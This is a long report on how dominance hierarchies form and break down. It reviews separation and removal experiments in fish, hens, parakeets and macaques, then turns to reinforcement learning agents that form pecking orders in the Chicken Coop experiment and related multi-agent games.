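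Large flocks might allow a comparison within one species, because a hen cannot easily learn to recognise a hundred others. The Poultry Site's *Production-related traits of layers reared in different sized flocks* describes an experiment with groups of 15, 30, 60 and 120 hens, with equal feeder space per bird. The researchers propose that an order based on individual recognition breaks down in large groups, where hens become less aggressive and more tolerant.

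Hens may have ways to reduce fighting other than forming a hierarchy. Measurements of body weight and egg size give this idea uncertain support. Hens in groups of 30 and 120 weighed less than those in groups of 15 and 60, so weight did not consistently rise or fall with group size. Eggs were smallest in the groups of 30. Bellah notes that Guhl found evidence of a peck order among 96 hens, though it was less stable than in small flocks.

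Low aggression in a settled group can have causes other than its dominance order. Crowded cages greatly reduce fighting among hens, and Hughes (1982), in *The social behaviour of the fowl*, gives two possible reasons. A dominant bird nearby may inhibit the others, or hens may become so used to close contact that it no longer provokes them. Only the first explanation depends on dominance, and counting attacks alone might not distinguish it from the second.

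The effect of rank is also hard to separate from that of familiarity in any group that has been together for a while. Animals get to know one another as they form an order, and either process could reduce fighting. Grethen, Gómez and Toscano observed 418 laying hens and describe ranks in unchanged groups as the result of consistent submission by subordinates. This fits the view that yielding reduces fighting, but subordinates can yield consistently only if they recognise those above them or can see some sign of their rank.

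Strauss and Shizuka describe an experiment in which researchers altered the head plumage of golden-crowned sparrows to signal higher dominance. This affected who dominated whom among strangers but not among familiar flockmates, which suggests that the birds relied on plumage until they knew each other and on recognition afterwards. Two familiar sparrows might therefore fight less because they have a settled relationship, or because neither has much left to learn about the other.

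To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to disrupt the order without introducing strangers. Parakeet studies that removed one bird and later returned it to the same companions come closer to this than studies that moved hens between flocks. If familiar animals changed ranks with little extra fighting or injury, the benefits that Guhl and Allee saw in organised flocks would be better explained by the hens keeping the same companions than by a stable order.

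## Animal studies of rank reversals and overthrows

Researchers can disturb a dominance hierarchy without introducing unfamiliar animals by separating a group and reuniting it, or by removing one member and returning it later. In both kinds of experiment, the old hierarchy often does not re-form.

### Fish that met twice

In an experiment published in 2002, Ivan Chase and colleagues let pairs of cichlid fish settle which was dominant. They then separated the fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget one another, and reunited the same pairs. The same fish dominated both times in 94 percent of pairs, according to Chase and Lindquist (2016) in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*. In groups of four, the same fish dominated both times in only 75 percent of pairs, and 73 percent of the groups formed a different order at the second meeting.

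Neither luck nor fighting ability alone explains these figures. If each meeting had produced a random linear order, about 4 percent of groups would have formed the same order twice, but 27 percent did. If all six pairs in a group had been as consistent as the isolated pairs, and independent of one another, about 69 percent would have done so. Isolated pairs almost always sorted themselves by some lasting difference, but the presence of two other fish disturbed this.

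Past defeats also predicted later contests less well in groups than in isolated pairs. In a cichlid species with a loser effect, recent losers lost 87 percent of their next contests in pairs but 59 percent in groups of four, a rate not significantly different from chance. Winner–loser models may therefore rely too heavily on experiments with isolated pairs.

The fish had forgotten one another, so the experiment tests how an order forms and provides only indirect evidence about how long one lasts. It shows that the same animals, with much the same abilities, can form several different orders. An order may persist because the fish remember it, and they may form a different one after an interruption.

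### Dynamic stability

Ranks can also change while a group stays together. Chase and Lindquist describe 12 hours of observations of the 14 groups of four hens that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk later compared with DomWorld. They update the order after every attack, treating the most recent attacker in each pair as dominant. In one group, the hens traded attacks for about 20 minutes before the counterattacks stopped. Counterattacks occurred again between the 80th and 120th minutes, and twice more the next day. Over the two days, this group switched nine times between a linear order and one with a cycle. About half of the 14 groups had a cycle at least once.

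Chase and Lindquist propose that two rules are enough to produce this pattern. Every pair interacts, and cycles turn into linear orders much faster than linear orders turn into cycles. Suppose A dominates B and C, B dominates C, and C then attacks A. The three hens now form a cycle, and any one of three further attacks would end it:

| Next attack | New order |
|---|---|
| A attacks C | A, B, C |
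| B attacks A | B, C, A |
| C attacks B | C, A, B |

Only the first restores the old order. If cycles end 20 times as fast as they form, the three hens will spend about 5 percent of their time in a cycle, compared with 25 percent if their relationships were random. An observer who checks occasionally will almost always find a linear order, and may not notice that C has gone from the bottom to the top.

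Chase and colleagues reported this dynamic stability in chickens, cichlids and mice in 2022. Strauss and Shizuka note that it continued after the groups had established an order.

How often ranks seem to change depends on how dominance is defined. If the latest attack decides who is dominant, a single peck in return counts as a reversal. Drews's definition requires a consistent outcome, so many of the same episodes would count only as brief lapses in an unchanged relationship. The hens' nine switches are therefore good evidence that groups return to a linear order, but weaker evidence that overthrows are frequent.

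### Parakeets that came back

Masure and Allee could not tell whether a lost fight, an injury or two weeks' absence had sent their second-ranking cock to the bottom of the flock. Experiments on monk parakeets suggest that absence alone can cause such a drop.

For *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns* (2026), van der Marel, Francis and colleagues observed 51 captive birds in four groups between 2020 and 2022 and recorded 118,219 aggressive events. They left a group of 20 undisturbed in 2020. In 2021, they watched another group for 31 days before removing any birds. In 2022, they experimented on two groups of 11.

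For each removal, the researchers netted the whole group in the morning, took out one bird chosen for its rank, and released the rest. The removed bird spent eight days alone in a cage, away from its group but near other parakeets. The researchers then returned it to its group. They did this with 15 birds, nine from the top of the order, four from the middle and two from the bottom.

None of the 15 birds regained its former rank on return, as the same team had found in an earlier analysis of these experiments. The team concluded that events in the group during a bird's absence affected its rank more than the bird's own characteristics or older relationships did. Van der Marel and colleagues then examined how the returns affected aggression in the group.

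They calculated each bird's aggression balance, the share of its aggressive interactions in which it was the aggressor. A score of 1 means the bird was always the aggressor, and 0 means it was always the target. The 15 birds scored an average of 0.45 lower after their return than before their removal, with formerly top-ranked birds now mostly targets instead of aggressors. Their companions' scores rose slightly.

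In the three days after its return, a bird received an average of 533 attacks, compared with 218 for birds of similar rank in the three days before. Both kinds of bird had about the same number of attackers, roughly four fifths of the group. The returning birds therefore faced more frequent attacks from each attacker rather than a larger alliance.

The most dominant birds received more attacks on their return than lower-ranking ones. But when van der Marel and colleagues compared returning birds with others of similar rank, they did not find that the difference in attacks depended significantly on whether the returning bird had come from the top of the hierarchy. The extra aggression may therefore not have been specific to former leaders.

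Total aggression in the groups stayed roughly level, at about 1,700 events per three days. Familiar animals had changed ranks without fighting more overall, which makes it more likely that strangers, rather than the loss of an order, caused much of the harm in Guhl and Allee's disturbed flocks. However, the parakeet researchers counted only cases in which one bird made another move away, and did not measure injuries. Things also became much worse for the returning bird even though the total stayed level. It received 533 attacks, nearly a third of the average total for a whole group.

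### Changes in whom the birds attacked

Van der Marel and colleagues also classified each three-day period by how the birds chose their targets, using the three patterns from the earlier survey of 85 species. In the pattern called bullying, birds concentrate their attacks on those ranked far below them. After a top bird returned, the group switched to bullying or continued it in eight of nine cases. After a top bird was removed, the most common pattern was attacking any lower-ranked bird.

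The birds may have switched to bullying to keep the ranks they had gained, but the switch could also be due largely to attacks on one bird. If a former leader comes back near the bottom and receives a large share of all attacks, the birds will appear to prefer targets far below them in rank, even if the others treat one another as before.

It is less clear that removals and returns made the patterns change more often. In the experimental groups, 16 shifts came directly after a removal or return, and another 16 came during the stabilisation periods in between. There were 30 removals and returns, and about as many intervals without either, so a shift was about equally likely in both cases, at roughly 50 percent. (The article's discussion gives a total of 29 shifts instead of 32, which would make the rate in the quiet intervals slightly lower.)

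The undisturbed groups had no shifts, but the 2020 group is weak evidence because the pandemic cut its observations to three periods. The 2021 group is more informative, because the same 20 birds kept one pattern for ten periods and began to shift only during the experiment. That fits the idea that the effects of a disturbance last well beyond three days. Repeated netting could have contributed, though, since the researchers caught every bird on removal days. They note that neither a thunderstorm nor the unplanned removal of two injured birds had produced a shift in the same group, but agree that only a separate control experiment could rule out an effect of handling.

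The two 2022 groups also weren't entirely fresh evidence, because 14 of their 22 birds had taken part the year before.

### Hens that grew up

If strength determines rank, the order should change as animals grow up, because some mature faster or further than others. *Coup in the coop* (Grethen, Gómez and Toscano, 2023) ranked hens in six pens at 10–12 weeks of age and again at 24 weeks, after most had probably started to lay. The pens held either 20 or about 120 hens, and group membership stayed the same apart from five deaths.

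Only two pens, both small, provided enough contests to compare the two ages directly. Each had a clear and largely cycle-free order at both ages, but the order changed greatly between them. The average hen moved six places in one pen and four in the other, while a random reshuffling of 20 hens would move the average hen almost seven. In both pens, the top hen fell to one of the lowest ranks, and the hens that had been second and third rose to the top. When the researchers pooled the two periods for one of these pens, the hierarchy looked almost flat, as if rank hardly affected who won, because pooling had combined two clear but different orders.

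Grethen and colleagues describe a systematic "fall from grace" of the highest-ranking hens in all six pens, but the evidence from the large groups is weaker than this suggests. Of the 83 hens in those groups that had won the most contests when young, 12 percent later ranked in the top tenth and 9 percent in the bottom tenth. Both figures are close to the 10 percent expected by chance, so early success in these groups barely predicted later rank.

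Hens that had both won and lost often when young tended to rank high later. They may have kept challenging hens above them until some of the challenges worked. However, a few hens with extreme records probably account for much of this association.

The hens' growth may not have caused the changes. The researchers moved every group to a new pen at 17 weeks, between the two sets of observations, and caretakers noticed more comb injuries afterwards. But Grethen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rehousing did not increase aggression among hens, so the move is not an obvious explanation either. The young hens may also not have fully settled their order, since the researchers saw more aggression at 24 weeks than at 10–12 weeks.

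Two older studies found stable dominance orders in chickens as they matured, but their flocks included males, which tend to suppress fighting among hens. An experimenter could isolate the effect of growth by keeping some groups in the same pen throughout and recording when each hen begins to lay. If early-maturing hens in those groups overtook later ones, changed ability would be a much more convincing cause.

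### Rising with the help of allies

Female spotted hyenas inherit their rank by convention rather than earning it through individual strength, so a female that overtakes one above her breaks that convention. Strauss and colleagues also describe this convention in many Old World monkeys.

Eli Strauss and Kay Holekamp studied rank reversals in wild hyenas in 2019. According to Strauss and Shizuka's summary, lower-ranking females overtake higher-ranking ones with support from coalitions. This is the clearest field evidence in this report for the theoretical prediction that allies can make revolt worthwhile for an animal whose own strength has not changed. The evidence is observational, though, and hyenas may also prefer to support a female that is already rising.

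Alliances can be just as important in keeping a family at the top. Female rhesus macaques inherit rank through their mothers and usually stay in their birth group, while males leave. Each group contains several matrilines, or families descended through females, and one whole matriline can rank above another.

In 2009, one matriline overthrew the ruling one at a field station of the US National Institutes of Health. The fighting caused such severe injuries that staff permanently removed most of the defeated family (Wooddell, Kaburu and colleagues, 2016, *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch*). By 2014, that family had only five of the troop's 49 adults and ranked last of the three families. Even so, one of the five was the troop's top-ranking male, so an individual's rank can differ sharply from its family's.

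In September 2014, the staff removed an 18-year-old female, H1, because of a chronic illness. She was the oldest member of the new ruling family, though she was not among the three highest-ranking females. Her younger sisters ranked first and second among the females, two of her sons ranked second and third among the males, and she had seven offspring in the troop.

Wooddell and colleagues compared the three months before and after H1's removal. They measured instability by how often animals changed rank, relative to the number present. This instability index rose from 0.039 to 0.128 in H1's family but hardly changed in the other two. High-ranking members of the family also chased and attacked others much more often. Within a month, another female in the family had risen above all seven of H1's offspring, and observers saw a large wound on her.

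The evidence on serious injuries is mixed. Before the removal, four of the troop's nine recorded severe attacks took place within H1's family, compared with all six afterwards. The family's share rose significantly, but much of the rise came from a drop in the other families' severe attacks, from five to none. Severe aggression became less common in the troop as a whole.

H1's departure was also not a planned experiment. It fell in the breeding season, when macaques compete more, although records from the previous breeding season show no similar concentration of severe attacks in her family. The family's order was only about nine months old, following an internal overthrow the winter before, so H1's removal may have destabilised an already fragile order.

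Research on captive macaques suggests that a ruling family is more likely to be overthrown when individuals are missing. Wooddell and colleagues cite Oates-O'Brien and colleagues' 2010 study of overthrows in large breeding groups as evidence that losing dominant animals makes groups less stable. They also cite a study in which matrilines without a matriarch received more wounds than those with one.

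### Animals that police others

H1's offspring may have lost rank because she no longer fought on their side, or because she no longer policed the family by stepping in to stop fights. Wooddell and colleagues knew that she managed conflicts among her offspring but had no systematic data on her interventions.

Jessica Flack and colleagues tested the importance of policing more directly by removing the individuals that did it from a group of pigtailed macaques. Van der Marel and colleagues summarise the result as a general destabilisation of the group's social structure. This is evidence that powerful animals sometimes keep the peace, though they may do so for their own benefit, for instance to protect relatives or prevent rivals from forming an alliance.

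Removing a policing animal also removes a dominant animal and any support it gave its allies. A stronger test would compare removing the policing animal with removing an equally high-ranking one that rarely intervenes. If conflict increased only when the policing animal was removed, the loss of policing would be the likely reason. Among the parakeets, total aggression did not rise when top birds disappeared, so a group does not always need its highest-ranking member to limit fighting.

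### Ability, allies or absence

Of the possible causes, a change in group membership has the best experimental support. Subordinates can respond quickly to an absence. In a cichlid experiment reported by Stanford News (2005), the researcher Burmeister removed the dominant male from a tank an hour before the lights came on. Once it was light, the subordinate male changed colour within minutes and began to threaten and chase other fish. Burmeister said the fish needed only two to ten minutes to become dominant after the change began.

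That male took a vacant place and did not have to revolt. The parakeets' former leader, however, came back, and the others refused to yield to it. An absence may allow subordinates to stop yielding to an animal without first fighting it. By the time it returns, they expect it to yield to them.

It seems that an order can break down without a change in ability. After two weeks apart, 94 percent of the isolated pairs of fish had the same winner as before, so their relative abilities had probably changed little. Yet most groups of four formed a new order. Eight days alone might have weakened the parakeets, but van der Marel and colleagues report no measurements of strength.

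The effect of allies is hard to separate from the effect of absence. A macaque that loses her mother loses a group member and a supporter at once. A parakeet returning to its group may also have found that its partner had bonded with another bird, which an analysis of aggression alone could not reveal. The best evidence that allies matter independently comes from hyenas that rise in rank while the animals above them are still present.

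Absence may also look more important than it is because researchers can easily take a bird out of a cage, while making a subordinate stronger or giving it a new ally is much harder. None of these studies measured fighting ability before and after a reversal, so they did not test the prediction that an order can survive a large change in strength and then break suddenly.

### Outside the cage

Captivity probably makes overthrows more violent. The defeated macaques at the field station could not move away from the victors, and staff ended the conflict by removing them. Wooddell and colleagues describe elephant families splitting up and ring-tailed lemurs evicting distant relatives after the loss of a matriarch. Where animals can leave, an overthrow may end in separation with fewer injuries.

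Captivity could also make a short absence more damaging to an animal's rank. Wild monk parakeets constantly join and leave flocks, which range from one bird to 95 and average about four, so absences that are unusual in a flight pen may be routine in the wild. If a bird lost its rank after every absence, wild parakeets would have to settle their relationships repeatedly. They might instead treat a returning bird much as they did before it left, or have no lasting order across the wider population.

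Evidence from other wild birds makes it plausible that some relationships survive an absence. *Wild birds respond to flockmate loss by increasing their social network associations* reports that researchers removed 23 birds and later released them. They saw 20 again, mostly at or next to the feeding station where they had caught them. The birds generally resumed feeding with their old companions, and the strongest associations before removal tended to be the strongest afterwards. However, these findings concern which birds fed together, and a bird could return to the same companions but rank below all of them.

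Van der Marel and colleagues are now testing whether captive parakeets react differently when group size, membership and the length of separations vary more like they do in the wild. If birds used to frequent separations kept their ranks after eight days away, the loss of rank in the earlier experiments would reflect how rarely those groups had changed.

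## Reinforcement learning agents that form a pecking order

Comparing arbitrary dominance orders with orders based on strength requires forming groups from scratch many times, which is hard with animals but easy with software agents. A researcher can start six agents with equal abilities and no history, let them learn who yields to whom, and repeat this hundreds of times.

### Pairs that split into two roles

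The simplest case has only two agents. A *Research update* from February (Rachum, 2023) describes two agents that played Chicken repeatedly. Each had its own neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network turned what the agent observed into a probability of pressing rather than yielding. One agent learned always to press and the other always to yield, although they were otherwise identical.

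The payoffs used earlier (5 for pressing against a yielder, −2 for yielding to a presser, −10 each for a clash and 0 if both yield) suggest how this happens. An untrained agent typically presses about half the time. Against such an opponent, pressing earns −2.5 on average and yielding earns −1, so both agents should become less aggressive at first. Once one of them presses less than 38 percent of the time, the feedback described earlier can fix their roles.

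The same split can appear in a task that isn't explicitly set up as a game of Chicken. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid, either head-on or at right angles. Each got a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. One agent learned to go straight and the other learned to step aside or wait, although a fair solution would have had both swerve a little. The agent that happened to find its goal first became the one that went straight.

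Reddi and Vinnicombe used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, so the result doesn't depend on the algorithm Rachum used. They don't report how many times they repeated the training or whether the agents ever swapped roles.

Two agents that don't adapt can keep fighting despite heavy losses, without either becoming dominant. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated players that relied on a "brute force" strategy clashed indefinitely in the game of Chicken. The same type of player had a large advantage against agents that learned, because the learners adjusted to it.

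### The Chicken Coop experiment

Rachum and colleagues extended the game to groups in an environment they call Chicken Coop. They released the work in 2024, and a proceedings version followed in 2025. Each population has six agents with separate networks, and training goes as follows:

1. In each episode, the program divides the agents into three random pairs.
2. Each agent observes its opponent's number, from 0 to 5, and nothing else.
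3. Both agents choose at the same time whether to press or yield, and receive the payoffs given above.
4. After 512 episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts each agent's network using the rewards from those episodes. The cycle then repeats.

The agents learn using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much a single update can change an agent's behaviour. Between updates, each agent meets each of the others about 102 times.

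Each episode lasts one round, so the algorithm credits an action only with its immediate reward. A subordinate in Chicken Coop therefore can't learn to accept losses now in the hope that the dominant agent will give in later, as a rebel could in the earlier calculations. It will stop yielding only by chance or if pressing already brings more reward than yielding.

Rachum and colleagues define an agent's "aggressiveness" as the share of meetings in which it presses. Two agents' "rapport" is the gap between their aggressiveness when they meet each other. This gap must exceed 0.55 for a dominance relationship. The name "rapport" is misleading, since a high rapport means the relationship is one-sided.

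In the four populations that Rachum and colleagues show in detail, every pair developed such a relationship. The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, because an agent that dominates three of its five opponents is aggressive in about three fifths of its meetings. Two of the populations formed linear orders, and the other two formed orders with cycles. In one of the populations with cycles, agents 1, 3 and 5 each dominated one of the other two. The table gives the approximate aggressiveness expected in a linear order and in that population.

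| Position | Linear order | Order with the three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% (agent 4) |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% (agent 0) |
| 6 | 0% | 0% (agent 2) |

### Arbitrary orders with few cycles

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, which formed 248 distinct hierarchies. Most of these appeared in only one population, and the most common appeared in three. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle.

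Six agents form 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can dominate the other, so there are 32,768 possible hierarchies. Of these, 720 are linear, one for each way of ranking the six agents from top to bottom. If a coin toss had decided every pair, about seven of the 300 populations (2.2 percent) would have been linear. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles arose once, 283 populations were linear.

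Chance seems to have determined which linear order a population formed. If 283 populations each drew one of the 720 linear orders at random, they would produce about 234 different orders, give or take five, and around five orders would appear three times. Rachum and colleagues found 231 different orders. If half of the 720 orders had been impossible, random draws would have produced only about 196.

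These results rule out a strong tendency for some agents to rank higher than others, though not a weak one. That makes Chicken Coop the clearest demonstration that a lasting hierarchy can form without differences in fighting ability. But it does not show that animal hierarchies form this way. The fish that Chase and colleagues separated and reunited formed the same order again far more often than chance would predict.

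An arbitrary order is useful only to agents that share it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that score a point if they both send the same symbol. One pair may learn to always send 0 and another to always send 1. Each pair then scores every time, but an agent from the first pair never scores with an agent from the second.

In Chicken Coop, mixing populations could be worse than having no order. Suppose two agents from different populations meet, and each follows the order it learned in its own population. If each presses half the time, independently of the other, both press in a quarter of their meetings. Each then averages −1.75, compared with −0.77 in the unsettled state and 1.5 when relationships are settled. Further training might fix this, but Rachum and colleagues kept their 300 populations separate.

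### Why so few cycles?

The payoffs don't explain the linear orders, because they favour them no more than orders with cycles.

If each agent stored a separate probability of pressing for each opponent, and learned it only from meetings with that opponent, nothing A learned from B would affect how it played against C. The outcomes of the 15 pairs would then be independent, and only about 2 percent of populations would form a linear hierarchy. Something must therefore connect an agent's behaviour towards one opponent with its behaviour towards the others.

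A plausible explanation for linear orders among Chicken Coop agents is that each agent generalises from one opponent to others. An agent's network uses many of the same weights whichever opponent it observes, so if pressing increases its reward against one opponent, training may make it more aggressive towards all of them. This would be a winner effect like the one in Leimar's models. If the generally more aggressive agent then tends to become dominant in each pair, the order will usually be linear, because agents ranked on a single scale can't form a cycle. Several explanations proposed for animals can't apply, because Chicken Coop agents do not differ in strength, have no positions in space, and can't watch other pairs to infer who will beat whom.

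Random differences between the untrained networks could have a similar effect. An agent that starts out more aggressive towards everyone could become dominant over most of the group, even if it generalised little from its later experience.

An early version of the experiment gives direct evidence of one kind of generalisation. Rachum reported in the February update that six agents usually settled on one of two conventions. In some runs higher-numbered agents pressed and lower-numbered ones yielded, and in others the reverse happened. The numbers meant nothing, so they worked like the arbitrary cues in Maynard Smith and Parker's theory.

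Rachum (2023), in another *Research update* from April, traced this to how the agents received the number. It entered the network as a single quantity, so 4 was closer to 5 than to 0. A network can easily learn to press against every opponent below some number and yield to every opponent above it. Rachum then tried one-hot coding, which gives each opponent its own on-off input, so no two numbers are closer than any other two. In the run he showed, the agents took longer to form an order, the order no longer followed their numbers, and it contained a cycle in which agent 5 dominated agent 4, agent 4 dominated agent 2, and agent 2 dominated agent 5.

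One run cannot show how often one-hot coding produces cycles. The later paper says that agents observe an "index number" but doesn't explain how that number enters the network. If the 300 populations had behaved like the early runs, two orders should have been far more common than the rest, but they weren't. If those populations used one-hot coding, the April run was unusual, because only about one population in 18 had a cycle.

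An experimenter could test the generalisation hypothesis by replacing each network with a table that has one entry per opponent. If the hypothesis is right, nearly all the linear orders should disappear. Starting all the networks with the same weights would show how much the initial differences matter.

### Mistaken identity

To test whether agents need to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They varied the accuracy of identification from 0 to 100 percent in ten-point steps and trained ten populations at each level. Rapport between agents fell as identification became less accurate.

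The experiment changed recognition directly, so it is good causal evidence that recognition affects how one-sided relationships become. But mistaken identity would lower rapport even among agents that had learned a perfect order. For example, suppose the third and fourth agents in a linear order each see a random number half the time, and yield if they see their own. The third would press against the fourth in only 75 percent of their meetings, instead of always, because it would sometimes mistake the fourth for an agent above it. The fourth would press in about 17 percent. Their rapport would be 0.58, only just above the threshold, although each still followed its place in the order. Some of the decline may therefore come from agents misapplying an order, and some from a failure to form one.

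Relationships can be unequal even at zero accuracy, when agents can't tell their opponents apart. As calculated earlier, two of the six agents can settle into always pressing while the other four always yield. Eight of the 15 pairs would then have the highest possible rapport, but the group would not have a full pecking order.

### Passing an order to untrained agents

If each agent has learned its own part of the order, a few members might be able to pass it on to newcomers. Rachum and colleagues kept between zero and four agents from a trained population of six and replaced the rest with untrained agents. They did this 30 times for each number of agents kept, in each of ten trained populations. They then measured fidelity, the share of relationships between newcomers that matched those between the agents they had replaced.

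With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median fidelity was 80 percent, or roughly five of the six relationships between newcomers. Two unrelated linear orders of four agents would agree on half of the six relationships on average, and would agree on at least five about 17 percent of the time.

Generalisation could explain how two experienced agents settle relationships in which they take no part. Suppose newcomer A replaces an agent that dominated both experienced agents, while newcomer B replaces one that was subordinate to both. The experienced agents yield to A and act aggressively towards B. If A then becomes more aggressive towards everyone and B less so, A will probably come to dominate B as well.

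A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. In a linear order of six, two experienced agents chosen at random will, on average, treat the two members of half the newcomer pairs differently. If all of those pairs settled as before and chance decided the rest, average fidelity would be 75 percent and the median would be five relationships out of six, which is close to the actual result. If the newcomers did not generalise at all, they could learn nothing about one another from the experienced agents, and average fidelity should stay near 50 percent.

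Rachum and colleagues say that dominant agents enforce the order by punishing those that disobey. This can work even if the agents aren't trying to punish, because pressing an opponent that usually yields brings the most reward.

The paper describes training the newcomers but mentions no further training of the experienced agents. If the experienced agents' networks stayed fixed, no newcomer could have overthrown them, however persistently it tried. The test would then show that newcomers adapt to members that never change, but not whether an established order can survive while all the agents are still learning.

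Rachum and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure, with each set of newcomers teaching the next, so that the order could persist after all its original members were gone. But if about one in five relationships between newcomers changed each time, the order would gradually drift from the original.

### Faster learning and unstable ranks

The agents learned at different speeds in different experiments. The researcher chooses the learning rate, a number that controls how much each update changes the network.

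| Experiment | Agents per population | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 populations | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Mistaken identity | 6 | 0.000002 |
| Newcomers | 6 | 0.00002 |
| Comparison with mice | 12 | 0.00003 |

In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, Rachum and colleagues found that an agent could hold one rank firmly for many updates, then move to another and hold that one firmly until it moved again. Rachum's April update describes a run in which agent 5 began at the top and lost its place to agent 4. Agent 1 soon took over and stayed on top until the end.

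These changes matter for whether orders last, because nothing outside the learning process had changed. The group kept the same members, who were equally strong and had no allies. A likely explanation is that a larger update can turn a few unusual results into a big change in behaviour. A dominant agent that presses in 95 percent of its meetings with a subordinate keeps its position as long as that figure stays above 38 percent. It would take many small updates in the same direction to bring the figure below that level, but perhaps only a few large ones. If agents generalise, losing dominance over one agent could also make an agent less aggressive towards others, causing it to fall several places at once.

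The stability of the 300 populations therefore depends partly on the learning rate the researchers chose. The paper doesn't give the rate above which ranks became unstable, or how often they changed. Since faster learners also reach a settled order sooner, a systematic test would train the same number of populations at each of several rates and count the reversals per thousand meetings.

Ranks may also be very stable because the agents rarely experiment. A subordinate that presses in only 1 percent of its meetings with a dominant agent does so about once between updates, so it would be slow to discover that pressing had become worthwhile.

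### Resemblance to hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compare their agents with the 14 groups of four hens that Chase and colleagues studied. In both, average aggressiveness falls from the top rank to the bottom. This similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the ranks themselves come from aggressive behaviour. Rachum and colleagues also left out every Chicken Coop population with a cycle, which makes evenly spaced steps almost inevitable.

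They add that hens and agents both tend to keep their positions. But when Chase and Lindquist judged dominance in each pair by the latest attack, one group of these hens switched nine times in two days between a linear order and one with a cycle. Agents trained at the low learning rate showed no comparable instability in the four sample populations.

Rachum and colleagues compared where cycles occur in the hierarchies of mice and agents. They used records of 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed for 22 days, and they trained 30 populations of 12 agents. For each position in the order, they measured how often a single individual held it, rather than several tied in a cycle. In both mice and agents, cycles were least common at the top and bottom.

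The researchers chose the learning rate for this experiment "to find the maximum similarity" between the mice and the agents. The match therefore shows that the model can resemble mice at some setting, but it isn't a successful prediction. The pattern would also arise in almost any order that is close to linear. Reversing one randomly chosen relationship in a linear order of 12 creates a cycle containing the two individuals and everyone ranked between them, unless the two are adjacent in rank. The cycle would include the sixth position 59 percent of the time, but the top position only 15 percent.

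A stricter test would fit the learning rate to one set of mice, then use it to predict results in another set, such as how often ranks reverse or how long cycles last.

### People who differ in strength

People playing a related game also form hierarchies, but their fights can reveal who is stronger. Przepiorka, Rutten and colleagues (2020), in *How dominance hierarchies emerge from conflict*, gave people in small groups different abilities and told them how ability was distributed in their group. The study varied whether people knew their own ability and whether they could see their partners' past interactions. Conflict gave the players information about ability, which reduced later conflict, as the study's game-theoretic model had predicted.

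Rachum and colleagues say that hierarchies formed in this experiment whether or not players knew one another's capabilities at the start. In *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, Szekely and Gambetta (2020) put more weight on reputation. They report that hierarchies emerged when players could learn about one another's records, and that reputation only eventually reduced conflict.

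Szekely and Gambetta ran a related experiment in which players fought by competing to hold a painful sitting position against a wall for longer. One player had 3 units and could challenge another who had 10. If the second player yielded, they swapped amounts. If the second player resisted, they fought, and the winner got 6 units and the loser nothing. Resisting was therefore the better choice only for a player with a better than even chance of winning. Players fought less when challengers could see grades based on how long their opponents had held the position earlier.

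A clash in Chicken Coop has no winner, and both agents always get −10. An agent can learn from it how its opponent behaves, but the two don't differ in strength. In a hierarchy among people who have learned who is stronger, a subordinate who becomes stronger has a reason to revolt. Chicken Coop's hierarchies formed without information about strength, so they aren't evidence of whether a hierarchy based on strength would last.

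Reputation can also encourage fighting. Szekely and Gambetta cite experiments by Stephen Benard in which people became more aggressive when others could learn about their behaviour, since a tough reputation could deter future opponents. Chicken Coop agents lack this incentive because a meeting affects only the two agents in it, and neither takes later rounds into account.

### Later work and untested conditions

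As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of Chicken Coop. A replication would be easy to run because the project's code page, *Chicken Coop*, gives the commands for the 300 populations and for the tests of recognition, transmission and cycles.

More recent studies of hierarchy among artificial agents measure other things. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) trains agents on a shared task and calculates how much each one's actions would change if another's state changed slightly. An agent counts as a leader if the others depend on it more than it depends on them. This measures influence, which an agent can have even if no other agent yields to it in a conflict. The method also gives each agent a single score, so it can't detect cycles, and it treats any difference between two scores as a hierarchy.

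*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) models agents that coordinate without central control, and varies how much they differ at the start and how strongly they mutate. It measures how consistently interactions across the whole network run in one direction. Neither study tests whether Rachum and colleagues' results hold with other learning algorithms.

A replication that changed only the algorithm would keep the condition most favourable to a hierarchy, a game with two opposed equilibria and no signal that would let the agents take turns. Pairs settled into one of the two equilibria, which is not very surprising in such a game. The near absence of cycles is more informative because nothing in the payoffs favours it. The researchers propose adding a disadvantage to high rank, several overlapping hierarchies and a shared goal, any of which could change what a subordinate gains by yielding.

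Chicken Coop also leaves out alliances, which helped lower-ranking hyenas overtake those above them. A third agent cannot join a clash between two others or observe that one has taken place. *Research update* (Rachum, January 2025) described work on agents that form teams. In one environment, six agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. The rules cancelled the reward for cooperation between odd- and even-numbered agents, and the agents formed two teams. In a second, less artificial environment, agents joined and left teams during training. Rachum did not combine these teams with a pecking order.

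## Reinforcement learning agents that exclude others or cooperate

An agent in Chicken Coop can only press or yield. In richer simulated worlds, agents walk around, collect food and temporarily disable rivals. They can drive one another away from the food altogether, and in some games they can also help each other or take turns.

### Scarce apples and frequent attacks

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which cooperating or attacking takes many steps, so agents must learn how to do it as well as whether to. In its Gathering game, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it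 lets the shooter collect apples without competition.

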